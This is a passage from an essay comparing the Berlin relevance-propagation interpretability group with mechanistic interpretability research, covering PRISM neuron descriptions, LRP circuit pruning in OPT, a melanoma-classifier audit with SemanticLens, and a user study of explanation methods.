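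To test a description, the researchers generated new texts that fitted it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary texts. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They ran the same test on features from existing sparse autoencoders:

| What PRISM described | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Rival method's single description |
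|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder features in Gemma | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best-of-five column favors PRISM because PRISM gets five attempts and the rival method gets one. When the researchers randomly assigned GPT-2 XL's descriptions to the wrong neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the rival's real descriptions. It is fairer to compare that 0.65 with the 0.85 PRISM scored when its descriptions were matched to the right neurons. This comparison still supports the claim that PRISM finds at least one accurate description of a typical neuron. PRISM's average description was no better than the rival's.

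PRISM offered no improvement for autoencoder features, and both methods did little better than guessing. The Gemma features had the most uniform sets of descriptions, which suggests that each feature had a single meaning, yet texts that fitted those descriptions activated the features only slightly more than ordinary texts did. The researchers concluded that neurons were easier to describe reliably than autoencoder features, and saw this as further reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders make models more interpretable.

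That conclusion needs some caution, because no model in the test supplied both neurons and autoencoder features. The difference could be due to the models or to the layers the features came from. If these results hold up, the Berlin group lost less by coming late to sparse autoencoders than the autoencoders' popularity would suggest. It lost more by not examining neurons with several meanings in language models until 2025, five years after *Zoom In* described the problem.

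PRISM uses activations and does not require LRP. The problem it addresses, its vocabulary and the competing methods all come from mechanistic interpretability, so Berlin researchers were by then working directly on the other community's questions.

### From scores to algorithms

CRP can also trace relevance from one hidden channel to the channels below it. For a picture of a bee-eater (a colourful bird), a channel for animals on branches drew its relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood and bright feathers. The resulting graph looks much like the one in *Zoom In* for a car detector that combines wheel and window detectors.

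But Olah and colleagues read their diagram from the weights, which are the same for every picture, while the bee-eater graph records where relevance went in one picture. The relevance might take a different path with another animal on another branch. A full account of the channel would have to predict its response to untried pictures. Olah and colleagues could test their account of the curve detectors by building replacements from it, but a list of relevance scores does not contain enough information to build a replacement.

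In 2025, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues brought LRP closer to research on circuits. They borrowed the term "circuit" from mechanistic research, along with the task of predicting the right name in sentences like the one about Ben and Anna. They used OPT-125M, a small open language model, and six sets of 128 sentences. LRP scored every weight by the relevance passing through it, and they averaged these scores over the sentences. They then removed the lowest-scoring weights, checking that the model could still do the task, and treated the remaining weights as the circuit.

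They compared LRP with gradients, neuron activations and Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it. With each method in its best setting, pruning by LRP could remove the most weights before the model failed. The main comparison did not include activation patching, the mechanistic community's standard test, so it doesn't show whether LRP finds better circuits than patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cited this work two months later in their paper on relevance patching.

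A circuit made of weights should appeal to anyone who liked the original Circuits thread, because weights are a fixed part of the model, while circuits found by patching usually describe how information moves through a particular kind of sentence. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues call their circuits independent of the input, but the choice of weights still depends on the sentences they averaged over. Averaging can also hide important weights. By their formula, a weight that raises the score of the right name in half of the sentences and lowers it equally in the other half gets a relevance of zero, even though it affects the score in every sentence.

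The experiment shows that the remaining weights are enough for the task, but not how they perform it. A description of the algorithm would include its steps and the components responsible for each. For example, the model might find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and copy the other one. Pruning narrows the search for those components.

For some purposes that may be enough. The same researchers tried to make OPT less offensive by comparing each neuron's relevance on ordinary text with its relevance on 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic replies. They subtracted the toxic score from the ordinary one and removed the neurons with the lowest results. For example, a neuron with scores of 0.5 (ordinary) and 0.6 (toxic) gets −0.1, and one with 0.1 and 0.5 gets −0.4. The method removes the second neuron first, even though the first matters more to toxic replies, because the first also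 matters much more on ordinary text.

Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of those in the affected layers, clearly reduced average toxicity without worsening the model's predictions of ordinary text. However, the prompt-by-prompt results come from the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so they don't show how well the method works on new prompts. LRP had little advantage for plain compression. With half of Llama-2-7B's weights removed, the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) was 7.14 with LRP and 6.94 with the simpler Wanda.

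Circuit researchers have found faults in their own methods too. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes attribution patching as fast but unfaithful, and edge pruning, which learns which connections to keep, as faithful but computationally demanding. Running attribution patching first and then edge pruning was 46 per cent faster than the baseline methods. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that existing methods typically work with whole attention heads or MLP blocks and miss the structure inside them. A Berlin researcher who had adopted circuit discovery in 2021 would have faced these problems as well as gaining the benefits.

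Relevance graphs have also been used to study language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) draws connections between hidden states and labels each with the positive or negative relevance that flows along it. To keep the graph readable, one version retains only a fixed share of the relevance between each pair of layers. Like the bee-eater graph, this can show a researcher where to look, but someone still has to work out what the model does there.

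### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

Olah wanted auditors to find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced something close to a search engine for this. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them, using CRP where possible. It then passes the crops through a version of CLIP, the model that matches images with text, and averages the results. This average places the neuron in the same space as written descriptions, so an auditor can type "watermark" and find the neurons that respond to watermarks. CRP then shows which predictions depend on those neurons.

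An auditor can also list the valid and invalid reasons for a prediction and see which neurons match neither list. Those neurons are worth examining because they may represent something nobody expected. In a widely used image classifier, the neurons that mattered for "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people. When researchers generated pictures that combined all three but contained no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. The network also used invalid or background features for all 26 other classes they checked, including a neuron for dark-skinned people that contributed to "steel drum".

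They then audited a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It had learned some of the signs that dermatologists use, but it also relied on reddish skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and slightly on rulers as evidence for it. To repair the network, the researchers tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining it on pictures with artificial versions of these artefacts added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures, but only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. With the neurons removed, a reddish tint still cut accuracy on pictures without melanoma by more than 20 per cent.

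The labels had evidently not identified everything that carried the unwanted information. The researchers could have used activation patching to look for the rest, giving each remaining neuron its value from the untinted picture and measuring how far the prediction recovered. This is perhaps the clearest example of what the group lost, because it had a medical model with a known fault and an incomplete repair, and the other community had a standard way to look for what the repair had missed.

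SemanticLens still borrows a good deal from mechanistic interpretability. Dreyer and colleagues treat neurons as parts with functions, measure how many meanings each has, and cite Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. They say their method would also work on autoencoder features, but they studied neurons and left autoencoders for later.

### Recruits, attention and frontier models

The group may also have lost potential recruits. A student who worried about advanced AI in 2022 could find tutorials, grants and training programmes that led to work on circuits, and might never have considered a doctorate on LRP. This is conjecture, since there seem to be no figures on where such students applied or why. Closer contact might also have brought the group's methods more attention. This is also conjecture, but it is consistent with how quickly a team that included Nanda cited the pruning paper.

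There is slightly more evidence about access to frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The pruning experiments and PRISM's tests on neurons used open models with up to 8 billion parameters. PRISM used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading commercial model, to write its descriptions, but the researchers did not examine that model's neurons. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind can study their employers' models. However, many academics in the mechanistic community also depend on open models, so joining that community earlier might not have given the Berlin group such access.

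### What distance may have preserved

Working apart may have protected some research that safety funders had less reason to support. The group kept testing its methods on medical images and on ordinary people, while much mechanistic research concentrated on language models. Achtibat and colleagues recruited people online, with no particular knowledge of AI, and asked them whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. There were 25 participants for each type of explanation:

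| Explanation | Noticed when the border mattered | Recognised when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| GradCAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients, the saliency method mechanistic researchers had adopted, did little better than guessing but were the most confident in their answers. Those who saw CRP did best but found the explanations the least clear. Both results would be useful to a bank that has to explain a refused loan, because an explanation can feel clear and still mislead. But no decision affected the participants, and they knew in advance which flaw to look for.

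It is uncertain whether the distance preserved this work. BIFOLD had public money and an interest in medicine, so its researchers would probably have kept working with medical data whatever they read about circuits. The group was also already borrowing from mechanistic research when it did the skin-cancer audit, so the two interests were compatible at least in that case.
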